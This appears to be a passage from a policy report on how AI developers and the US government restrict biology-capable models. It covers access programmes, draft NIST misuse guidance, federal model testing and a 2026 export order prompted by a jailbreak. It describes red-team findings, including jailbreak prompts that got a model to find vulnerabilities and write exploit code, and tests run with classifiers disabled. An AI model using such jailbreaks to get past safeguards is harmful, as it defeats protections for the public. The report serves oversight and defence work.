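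The biology tier for its main models has a public form and covers a wide range of work. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health, genomics, regulatory compliance, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", the checks an investor makes before putting money into a biotechnology firm. An institution may use the tier only for the activities in its approved application, so a firm approved to develop diagnostics may not use it to engineer viruses.

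GPT-Rosalind is for more specialised research. OpenAI introduced it in April 2026 for enterprises in the United States. In June it opened the preview to eligible organisations worldwide and offered a workspace managed by OpenAI to those without an enterprise account (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). OpenAI named the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk among the users.

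The June GPT-Rosalind model was only modestly better than GPT-5.5, OpenAI's general model. On OpenAI's own test of troubleshooting and improving laboratory protocols, GPT-Rosalind scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. In medicinal chemistry the scores were 27.5% and 25.1%, and in genomics 21.6% and 20.4%. These tests measure skill, so they don't show how many more questions an approved scientist can get answered.

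By November OpenAI had split GPT-Rosalind into two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for frontier biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organisations can use. Discovery customers must go through another review to move up to Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly because it has vetted Research customers more thoroughly. Having two tiers lets OpenAI approve a modest request without giving access to its most capable biology model. Anthropic has only one step, from Fable to Mythos, so it has to make a bigger decision about each applicant.

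University laboratories in the United States can apply for access through the Rosalind Academic Plan, which includes free seats. The principal investigator or another designated leader submits the application. The plan does not include API access, so a laboratory cannot connect the model to its own software through it. OpenAI's privacy arrangements with large companies do not automatically apply to the plan.

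None of the published terms for these programmes gives a federal agency a role in writing the criteria or approving customers. The ID check in the GPT-Rosalind preview uses a government-issued document, but OpenAI does the check. Officials may have advised the company privately, but no public document shows that they did.

Rosalind Biodefense is different because governments are among its users. OpenAI launched it on May 29, 2026, to help outside developers build tools for preparing for pandemics and other biological threats. OpenAI argues in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that advanced AI should give defenders a meaningful advantage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, the company pays for the developers' access, and the tools it has in mind include early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines.

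OpenAI also opened GPT-Rosalind itself to selected US government and allied partners with public-health or biodefence missions. The company said it had briefed the White House and several federal agencies (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). A briefing would have given officials a chance to object, but it wouldn't show that they approved or changed the programme. The only account of it comes from the company.

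| Programme | Who can apply | Location | What approval unlocks | Government role on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals at vetted organisations; by invitation in September 2026, by application since November | US organisations only in September; no location stated in November | Mythos with biology safeguards for professional research | "Partnership" in developing the programme and enrolling the first participants; agency and powers not named |
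| OpenAI: Special Access Program | Selected institutions with service agreements | None stated | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects | None |
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a verified purpose and insider controls | None stated | Main models for approved biology work | None |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Approved enterprise and business customers | Worldwide since June 2026 | Rosalind 5.5 for everyday research, with stricter monitoring | None |
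| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass an additional review | No separate rule stated | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set, GPT-6 Rosalind Research | None |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Academic Plan | University laboratories, through their principal investigator or lead | United States | GPT-Rosalind without the programming interface | None |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense | Vetted developers; selected government partners | US and allied governments; no location stated for developers | GPT-Rosalind, with OpenAI paying for developers | Agencies as users; OpenAI says it briefed the White House and agencies |

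The location rules in the table apply to organisations. American laboratories employ many scientists from abroad, and the published terms don't specify whether a foreign postdoc at an approved US laboratory may use Mythos. The postdoc's nationality could matter under the deemed-export rule if the government ever treated access to the model as a release of controlled technology.

### Can applicants see the criteria?

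Critics can fairly call the criteria opaque, though Anthropic's much more than OpenAI's. An applicant to OpenAI can read the contract, see what kinds of control the company expects, and appoint someone to oversee access before applying. But the applicant can't see how OpenAI weighs these things, or how much biosafety oversight is enough for a given kind of research. OpenAI tells refused applicants to follow the instructions in the decision notice and warns that applying again does not guarantee approval. Anthropic says it vets people and organisations, but its announcements don't explain how.

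Some of this secrecy is reasonable. An impostor who knows exactly which documents pass can forge them, and people do try to get around access rules. One operator regained access to Claude within days of a ban. But this justifies hiding only the methods for catching fraud. A company can still publish who is eligible, how long a decision takes and what share of applicants it rejects. The federal government publishes its rules on who may possess dangerous pathogens, even though those rules protect the pathogens themselves.

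Secrecy does more damage when the government helps decide who gets access. A laboratory that OpenAI rejects knows who made the decision, but one that Anthropic rejects can't tell whether the company doubted its biosafety or an official objected to its foreign partners. It therefore doesn't know whether to improve its procedures or complain to an agency, and it has no agency decision to challenge. Anthropic could fix most of this by naming the agency and saying whether that agency can veto an applicant.

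### Large institutions and small ones

OpenAI's conditions suit organisations that already have a compliance office. A big drug company has people who review access rights and run background checks. In a five-person start-up, the founder may also manage the laboratory and the IT systems, which makes it hard to split privileged jobs between people. The contract also requires a customer to cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses its access in breach of the terms and a third party brings a claim, a risk that a large firm can absorb or insure against more easily than a small one.

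Price is a smaller obstacle, because a laboratory that passes the checks does not pay extra for looser limits. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) for Mythos 5.2, compared with the $10 it charged for Fable 5.1 in September.

OpenAI has also taken steps to reduce the bias towards large organizations. The managed workspace it offered in June removed the need for an enterprise account, the academic plan gives free seats to US university laboratories, and Rosalind Biodefense pays for small developers who work on preparedness. These measures help a professor at an American state university a good deal, but they do much less for an independent researcher without an institution, who may have no route to access under the present rules.

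Safety depends more on whether someone supervises the work than on whether the institution is established. Colleagues and managers at an established institution may notice when someone misuses a model, but some of the scientists in Anthropic's September misuse cases had institutional backing, and a large institution has more people with access and more passwords to steal. A small laboratory with a careful director may supervise work better than a large one that only meets the formal requirements. Companies could give small laboratories narrower access under closer monitoring, much as OpenAI does with its Discovery tier.

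### American institutions and foreign ones

The complaint about American bias applies most strongly to Anthropic's programme as it stood in September and to OpenAI's academic plan. The two limits probably have different causes. Anthropic was coordinating with the government on when to admit foreign partners. OpenAI was already selling GPT-Rosalind to companies abroad when it limited its academic offer to US universities, so an export rule on the model probably doesn't explain the limit. OpenAI may find American universities easier to verify, or want to limit what it gives away. A university laboratory in Denmark can still apply, but it needs an enterprise or business agreement and doesn't get the free seats.

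Both companies work with organisations abroad. OpenAI has Novo Nordisk as a customer and allied governments in its biodefence programme. In October, Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) announced partnerships with 20 scientific foundations, institutions and research groups around the world, as part of a programme that gives researchers free credits. But credits pay for more use of a model and do not loosen its limits. In August, Anthropic offered scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project but said in the same announcement that biologists would have to stay on Opus. A foreign vaccine group could win the full amount and still have a weaker tool than an American group with access to Mythos.

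Starting with US organisations was defensible for a trial, because American officials can check American laboratories more easily and American courts can enforce contracts against them. This argument weakens as the programme grows, because Anthropic could check foreign laboratories through their own governments, starting with close allies. Delaying access for foreign laboratories also harms biosecurity, since the scientists closest to a new outbreak may well be outside the United States.

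## Federal guidance and testing on biological misuse

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute suggested that developers give different users different levels of access to a model's biology skills. This was more than a year before OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind or Anthropic opened Mythos to biologists. The suggestion is in an appendix to *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), which is voluntary guidance and still a draft. The institute, now called CAISI, also tests models for biological risk, but it can test an unreleased American model only if the company agrees.

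### Steps before and after release

The institute published a first draft in July 2024. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on it, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. A longer second draft followed on January 15, 2025. Its legal basis included Biden's Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to write guidelines for red-team tests. Trump revoked that order five days after the second draft was published. The draft also cites an act of Congress, so the revocation did not by itself prevent NIST from finishing it.

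The draft sets seven objectives for developers: identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor misuse afterwards, and disclose how they do all this. For each objective, the institute lists practices and the records that would show a developer had followed them, but developers may use other methods that achieve the same result.

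The draft deals throughout with marginal risk, the additional risk that a model creates beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. Marginal risk depends on uplift, which is how much one person gains from the model, as well as on how many people would misuse it and how much harm they could do. A professional laboratory that can already make a known pathogen gains little from a chatbot's instructions, so the chatbot adds little risk there. It may add much more risk if it helps beginners past a step that used to stop them.

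Comparing a model with a baseline of what is already available is sensible, because it avoids counting information found in any library as a risk of the model. But each release raises the baseline and makes the next release easier to justify. If one company sells a model that gives dangerous help, a second company can argue that its similar model adds almost nothing.

Before training, a developer following the draft would forecast the new model's abilities from similar models already in use and list who might misuse the new model and how. If the model's safety will depend on keeping it secret, the developer should build it only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft. After training, the developer can begin with cheap automated tests and move to more expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. Red teams should know at least as much about the safeguards as a real attacker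 would. If too much risk remains, the developer should consider changing or delaying the release. The institute also suggests leaving a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning after a model comes out.

The institute advised developers to watch for misuse after release, prepare a response, publish regular reports and share verified incidents with other companies. It also advised them to promise not to sue researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and to pay people who find them. OpenAI's reward for a universal biology jailbreak fits this advice, but the advice may not have prompted it, since such rewards were already an established practice in software security.

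The draft does not set a limit on acceptable risk. It leaves that to each organisation's "risk tolerance", so two companies could get the same worrying test result, both follow the guidance, and make opposite decisions about release. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds fit this approach, as would stricter or looser ones. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked NIST for more detail on this point in its comment on the second draft, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), suggesting, for example, that NIST link safeguards to levels of risk or harm.

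### The chemical and biological appendix

The second draft added a long appendix on chemical and biological weapons. It separates states from non-state attackers and describes three types of the latter: an organised violent group with some money, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. For each type, a developer would consider which barriers a model could remove. A model can explain a difficult laboratory step, but the attacker would still need a laboratory. A model might also encourage someone to try by making a project look easier than it is.

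In the appendix, the institute recommended that federal agencies supply threat profiles and that companies consult the agencies about sensitive findings. Companies understand their models, but agencies have sensitive information about attackers and past incidents. A company that followed this advice would test partly for dangers that officials had described to it in private. Outsiders might see the resulting restriction without learning that the government had contributed to it.

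The institute describes four kinds of test for measuring biological risk. Automated question sets are quick and broad. Task evaluations require the model to produce something usable, such as a laboratory protocol. In a third kind, experts question the model and judge its answers. Uplift studies compare people using the model with a group working without it, and the institute considers them generally more reliable than expert judgement.

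An uplift study needs enough participants to rule out a worrying effect, and their skill should match that of the attackers being studied. Laboratory studies should allow several attempts at each task, because people often improve after failing. By these standards, the 2025 trial with 153 novices had too few successes, and Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2, which had no comparison group, would not count as an uplift study. The institute also recommended looking closely at the best performers, because a small average gain could hide one participant who gained a great deal and who may be the one who matters for security.

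Testing realistically whether a model helps people make a deadly virus can itself be dangerous, so researchers could instead have participants make a harmless virus that requires similar skills. The institute says organisations "typically find" such substitutes valuable. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security considered this wording too weak and wanted NIST to recommend against testing with dangerous, transmissible agents. It argued convincingly that a developer whose red team gets an alarming answer may feel pressure to prove in a laboratory that the answer works, and that doing so would create the hazard the test was meant to prevent.

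The appendix also sorts biology tasks by how useful and how dangerous they are, and suggests access conditions for each group.

| Type of capability | Examples | Suggested access conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed dual-use | Reviewing literature, forming hypotheses, planning experiments | Basic identity check and monitoring |
| High-impact dual-use | Troubleshooting laboratory work, automating equipment, designing or synthesising agents | Also proof of institutional affiliation, with closer monitoring |
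| Predominantly harmful | Spreading an agent, evading checks on DNA orders | Highly restricted access and continuous monitoring |

OpenAI's two GPT-Rosalind tiers, Discovery and Research, look much like the first two rows. The resemblance may reflect federal influence, but developers had begun to limit access before the appendix came out. In 2024, the developers of the protein model ESM3 published only its smallest version and made the larger ones available on request, according to *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC). EBRC is a non-profit partnership of researchers, companies and government. The institute and companies may have learned equally from each other.

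The appendix is a poor explanation for Fable's original biology block, which covered even elementary biology, far beyond anything in the table. The institute had listed the risk of overly restricting beneficial work as one of the main challenges in designing safeguards.

### Open models and the limits of the draft

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download and run it. They can't reliably monitor or recall those copies, and users can remove the safeguards. The draft doesn't oppose open release, but the institute suggested first offering a model through a company-run interface to see how people use it, then considering whether to publish the weights. It also suggested that developers of open models collect reports of misuse and work with the websites that host their models.

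NIST said it had revised the second draft to make it proportionate and useful for developers of open models. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, so the comments seem to have changed the guidance. Open models are still difficult to safeguard in practice, because a biology classifier that runs on a company's servers offers no protection once a user runs the model on their own computer.

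Other commenters disagreed about which risks to cover. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) argued for separating predictable risks, such as those of a drug development tool, from risks that depend on context, such as those of a chatbot. A developer can plan for the dangers of a tool with one purpose, but a chatbot's risks depend on who uses it and for what. The center also wanted a way to report misuse after release, and the second draft includes one.

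The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted NIST to broaden its draft guidance, which is mostly about general-purpose models. The draft leaves out smaller specialised models, even though it repeatedly warns about new pathogens, which biological models are more likely to help design. Johns Hopkins argued that the largest biological models already met the draft's definition of a dual-use foundation model, and asked NIST to name them. It also wanted developers to test whether a chatbot could help a novice operate a specialised biological model. This second request seems more urgent for companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, because their models can help people use expert tools they couldn't have run alone.

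NIST appears to have neither finished AI 800-1 nor formally withdrawn it since comments closed on March 15, 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed the document as under consideration that December. A year later, NIST listed only the second draft, although it had meanwhile issued two higher-numbered documents in the same series, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4.

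The draft relies on an executive order that has since been revoked, and it refers developers to a 2024 research policy that the White House replaced in July 2026. CAISSI's new draft appears to cover only part of the subject. Its title mentions practices for evaluating uplift, but not advice on when to release a model or whom to let use it.

### The 2024 request on biological models

In October 2024 the institute asked for public comment on the specialised models that AI 800-1 mostly leaves out. NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) defined these as models that can help analyse, predict or generate novel chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. Its questions covered testing, safeguards, training data, models that work together, and AI's effect on existing defences such as screening DNA orders. Comments closed on December 3, seven weeks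 before the change of administration.

The definition covers everything from protein-design tools to automated laboratories. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) therefore suggested focusing on models that could contribute to a pandemic. It proposed closer review if the developer claims the model has a worrying ability, the training data are highly sensitive, or training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations, the threshold in Biden's order. It said that threshold would probably need regular revision as training became more efficient.

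Johns Hopkins also proposed a way to test such models using mostly existing tests. Developers already check how well a protein model predicts the effects of mutations by comparing its predictions with laboratory measurements. The same check can be used for viral proteins. ESM3's developers compared versions of the model trained with and without potentially concerning viral sequences. The version trained without them was worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but its performance on other proteins was not unduly harmed. Johns Hopkins recommended building a standard safety test from 217 existing datasets of measured mutation effects.

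Johns Hopkins acknowledged that the test has a limit. A model that predicts which virus variants will escape a vaccine is useful both to someone updating the vaccine and to someone trying to defeat it, so a high score alone isn't enough to decide what to do with the model or who may use it.

EBRC was more doubtful about controlling data. It said that restricting publicly developed datasets was probably not feasible, because biologists routinely share data across institutions and other groups could recreate what one group withheld. It gave the example of Evo, a model that generates genetic sequences, whose developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Within weeks, other researchers had added such genomes through further training. EBRC also said that restrictions could hold back useful models.

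The Evo and ESM3 results are compatible. Removing data can make a model less capable as released, but it gives much less protection if outsiders can get both the weights and the missing data, as they could with Evo. The case for filtering data is therefore strongest for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where the developer could also use a classifier.

EBRC was open to some restrictions. It suggested that NIST define worrying capabilities and that a panel of AI and biosecurity experts review proposals for public funding to build models that might have them. But it also described how unpopular access limits can be. When Google DeepMind offered AlphaFold 3 only through its own server, with a limit of ten submissions a day, many academics objected that they couldn't properly review the work. DeepMind later released the code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the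 weights, a change EBRC attributed to the scientists' backlash.

The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry body for developers of advanced AI, also replied, but its focus is general-purpose models. NIST's December 2026 news list includes no guidance resulting from the request. The comments are a useful record of the disagreements, but it is hard to argue that the request restricted any biological model.

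### How the federal centre tests models

Leading AI companies agreed under Biden to share details of their models with the new institute and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing and transparency, according to a November 2026 Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The agreements were voluntary, like the 2026 framework for review before release. They gave government scientists access to models that the companies could still change, which ordinary customers cannot get.

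The institute and its British counterpart used such access to test an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on October 22, 2024. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. According to NIST, the two institutes ran separate tests during a limited period and gave Anthropic the findings before release. They did the same with OpenAI's o1, but their report on that model has no separate section on safeguards.

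Models did better on tasks involving DNA and protein sequences when the testers gave them a programming workspace and bioinformatics software, a finding that later appeared in AI 800-1. A test that allows only plain questions and answers can therefore underestimate what a user with ordinary scientific tools could achieve. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, described the Claude results on biology and safeguards as revealing "significant shortcomings". That description may fit the safeguards finding, but skill with DNA sequences is harder to call a shortcoming, because most people who want it are doing ordinary research and the sequence tasks didn't measure how much a malicious user would gain.

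By 2026 the centre was also testing American models with some of their protections removed. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, it ran versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards such as classifiers disabled. The models could still refuse requests because the companies had trained them to do so. Disabling these safeguards gives a better measure of the full ability an attacker could use after getting past the classifier. To test the safeguards, the centre used the public versions with the classifiers on.

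Anthropic and OpenAI were free to use the 2024 results to strengthen a safeguard, delay a release or do nothing. A company document would show that federal testing had changed a biology restriction only if it named both the finding and the resulting change. Anthropic's August 2026 post on Fable comes closest to citing the government as a reason for a safeguard, but it relies on the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, not a test of Fable.

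### What the centre found in a Chinese model

The federal report on GLM-5.2 compares how models handle sensitive biology questions. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on June 16, 2026, and the centre, then still called CAISI, published its assessment on July 8. The centre put a private set of questions to GLM-5.2 and to several American and Chinese models, with and without publicly known jailbreaks, and measured how often each model fully complied and how much relevant detail it gave.

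GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI showed these results in charts without printing the percentages, so the order of the models is clearer than the size of the gaps between them. Jailbreaks did not help much and often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

The test did not check whether answers were correct. A model that confidently gave a long, wrong answer would score as less safe than one that refused, even if the answer would mislead an attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the report gives scores of 91.4% for GLM-5.2, 90.9% for Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. These questions are not about weapons, but the scores make it unlikely that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions simply because it knew too little science to recognise them.

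This weakens the marginal-risk case for some American restrictions. If anyone can download a model that answers a question, blocking the same answer in Claude or ChatGPT prevents less harm. CAISI also noted that users who run an open model themselves can remove its refusals, so CAISI's results are a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The argument therefore applies to help that GLM-5.2 can give, and much less to the more advanced research help that Anthropic restricts in Fable.

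The centre has also assessed other Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek. It doesn't need an agreement to do this because it can download the weights and run them on its own servers, as it did with GLM-5.2. Testing an unreleased American model requires the company's cooperation, and the company may expect some confidentiality in return. This could explain why Chinese models feature so prominently in the centre's published assessments, although an administration that wants American companies to succeed would also have little reason to object to this.

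### The centre's independence

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, and it took its present name between July and October 2026. The name changes matter less for biology than the changes in who runs the organisation and whom its staff answer to.

In April 2026 the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired. His replacement resigned after a few months, according to ABC News, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director. Also around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, OSTP director Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre, according to a report in The Information that Reuters summarised. The October plan would have moved senior staff to work under them.

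On November 8, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement of informal reporting to the White House. The story relied on two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the centre. Neither their account nor the report of the October plan explains who now decides which biological tests to run or which results to publish.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions on subjects from cybersecurity to biological weapons, or soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Biology experts and laboratory studies are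 expensive, so a lack of money could limit the centre's work on biological risk even without political interference.

The story gives no example of an official changing a biological finding. The halt in the centre's published safety reports, which Congress began asking about in August, is stronger evidence for the critics. The halt was not complete, since by early December NIST was listing the draft on uplift and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August. But neither publication includes the centre's findings on the biological risks of the newest American models. Without those findings, outsiders have little way to tell if officials soften one.

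The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. It did not say whether the centre can publish a finding that embarrasses the administration or an American company. In September Trump had also asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but when the story was published his administration had not said how it would check whether they complied.

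## Export controls and government review before release

The federal testing centre can report a problem with a model but can't stop a company from selling it. The Commerce Department has stronger powers under export law. On June 12, 2026, it barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a licence, and Anthropic shut both models down worldwide. The documented trigger was cybersecurity rather than biology, but the order applied to each model as a whole, so it affected biologists too. Other developers could also see what might happen if they turned down a government request.

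### How export law applies to a model

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sending a controlled item abroad is an export. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and passing it to a new user within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer. When the regulations require a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application.

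According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is called a deemed export. Lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign, so a Brazilian engineer with a green card needs no licence to see the technology, though one on a work visa may.

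Most licence requirements come from published rules. BIS can also privately tell one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

It is less clear whether exporting a model means handing over its weights, giving a foreigner an answer that contains controlled technology, or letting a foreigner use the model. Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export law, but ordinary customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect a developer's own foreign staff. A control on use would reach customers but is much harder to defend. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)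 cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the agency treated remote use of software as not an export. All three were still on the BIS website in June.

The Biden administration put some model weights on the control list in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as gone, while Mayer Brown describes it as one the administration has chosen not to enforce. The difference mattered little in June 2026, because Commerce did not rely on the rule, which had never covered access to a running model. The administration had promised a replacement, but Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* found no clear sign of its contents or timing.

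### Biology that export law already covers

The control list already includes many dangerous pathogens and toxins, some of their genetic material, equipment such as certain fermenters, and technology for developing or producing the listed organisms. A company may need a licence to teach a foreign employee an unpublished method for producing a listed toxin, even within the United States.

Two exclusions keep most academic biology outside these controls. The regulations do not cover published information, so a foreign scientist can read a journal article about a listed virus. They also do not cover the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons. The second exclusion does not cover controlled software or technology that someone else supplies for the research, so a laboratory doing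 entirely open science could still need a licence for one of its tools.

These rules are hard to apply to a chatbot because the developer can't know whether an answer will contain controlled information until the model has given it. If the model repeats a published protocol, the information still counts as published. If it works out a new way to produce a listed pathogen, the answer might count as controlled technology under the theory that Rozenshtein describes for dangerous outputs. Section 744.4 of the regulations also allows BIS to require a licence for an item that might be used to make chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. That section would be a more natural basis for a letter about biology than the provisions Commerce used in June, although officials would still have to show that using a model is an export.

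### The June 2 executive order

Trump had planned to sign a similar order on May 21 but held off because he worried it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2.

The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use this process to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework would let a company ask whether its model was covered, give agencies access for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

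The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* places the 30-day review period before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which could be some time before the public gets it. Press accounts usually describe the review as taking place in the 30 days before public release. The order also states that its section on model releases does not authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance.

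Some critics thought the order was too weak. Senator Josh Hawley told Roll Call (2026) that Congress should pass his bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal, which would make the Energy Department run mandatory reviews of advanced AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit, also wanted Congress to make reviews mandatory. Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could compel a company without a new law.

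### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its foreign employees. According to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

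Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. A US billing address doesn't show whether the user is a US citizen, and a company account may have users from many countries. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The dispute was about a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found prompts that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says the warning reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

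Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. It argued that recalling models on this basis would halt new releases across the industry, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

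Anthropic later tested how much the jailbreak added to what people could already do. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. By the marginal-risk reasoning in NIST's draft guidance, these results are good evidence that the reported prompts created little new danger. They are weaker evidence about Fable's safeguards as a whole, because officials could reasonably have worried that one successful method would lead to others.

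### The limited releases of June 26

Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations on an attached list. It also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Anthropic said that the approved customers were US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not change the rules for Fable 5, the version that ordinary customers had been using.

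On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. It had planned to release them openly. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government about their participation. It called this a short-term step and said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

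Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that, according to OpenAI, the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI's post mentions only sharing the customers' participation, which could mean anything from notifying officials to giving them a veto. On July 8 the administration gave OpenAI permission for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. If that report is right, officials had at least some control over when the preview ended.

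The GPT-5.6 limits were legally a request. No published export order required them, and OpenAI could have refused without a formal penalty. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after Commerce had forced its main rival to withdraw two models, so it would have been hard for the company to treat the request as optional.

### The withdrawal of June 30

Commerce lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which removed the licence requirement for exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, including deemed exports. Fable returned for users worldwide on July 1. Anthropic restored Mythos only for the approved US organisations and kept negotiating with the government over access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

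In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company admitted that the classifier would also flag harmless coding requests more often. This is one of the clearest cases of federal pressure changing a content restriction, because Anthropic names both the finding and the change that followed. However, the restriction concerned hacking, and the company reported no change to its biology rules as part of the settlement.

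Anthropic also promised the government more access in future. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it would give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, with company staff to help them test. It would also report serious jailbreaks, share its threat reports before publication and provide computing power for government research. A model with new biological abilities could fall within these promises, since they are not limited to cybersecurity.

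### Who approved access after June

On July 17, CNBC reported that the White House was now deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (summarised in Constantin 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government had to approve the partner lists for two cybersecurity programmes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, under an arrangement called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

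Both statements could be accurate, because a company may be free to stay out of the arrangement but need approval for each partner once it joins. In its answer, the White House did not explain what happens to a company that stays out, which was the important question after June 12.

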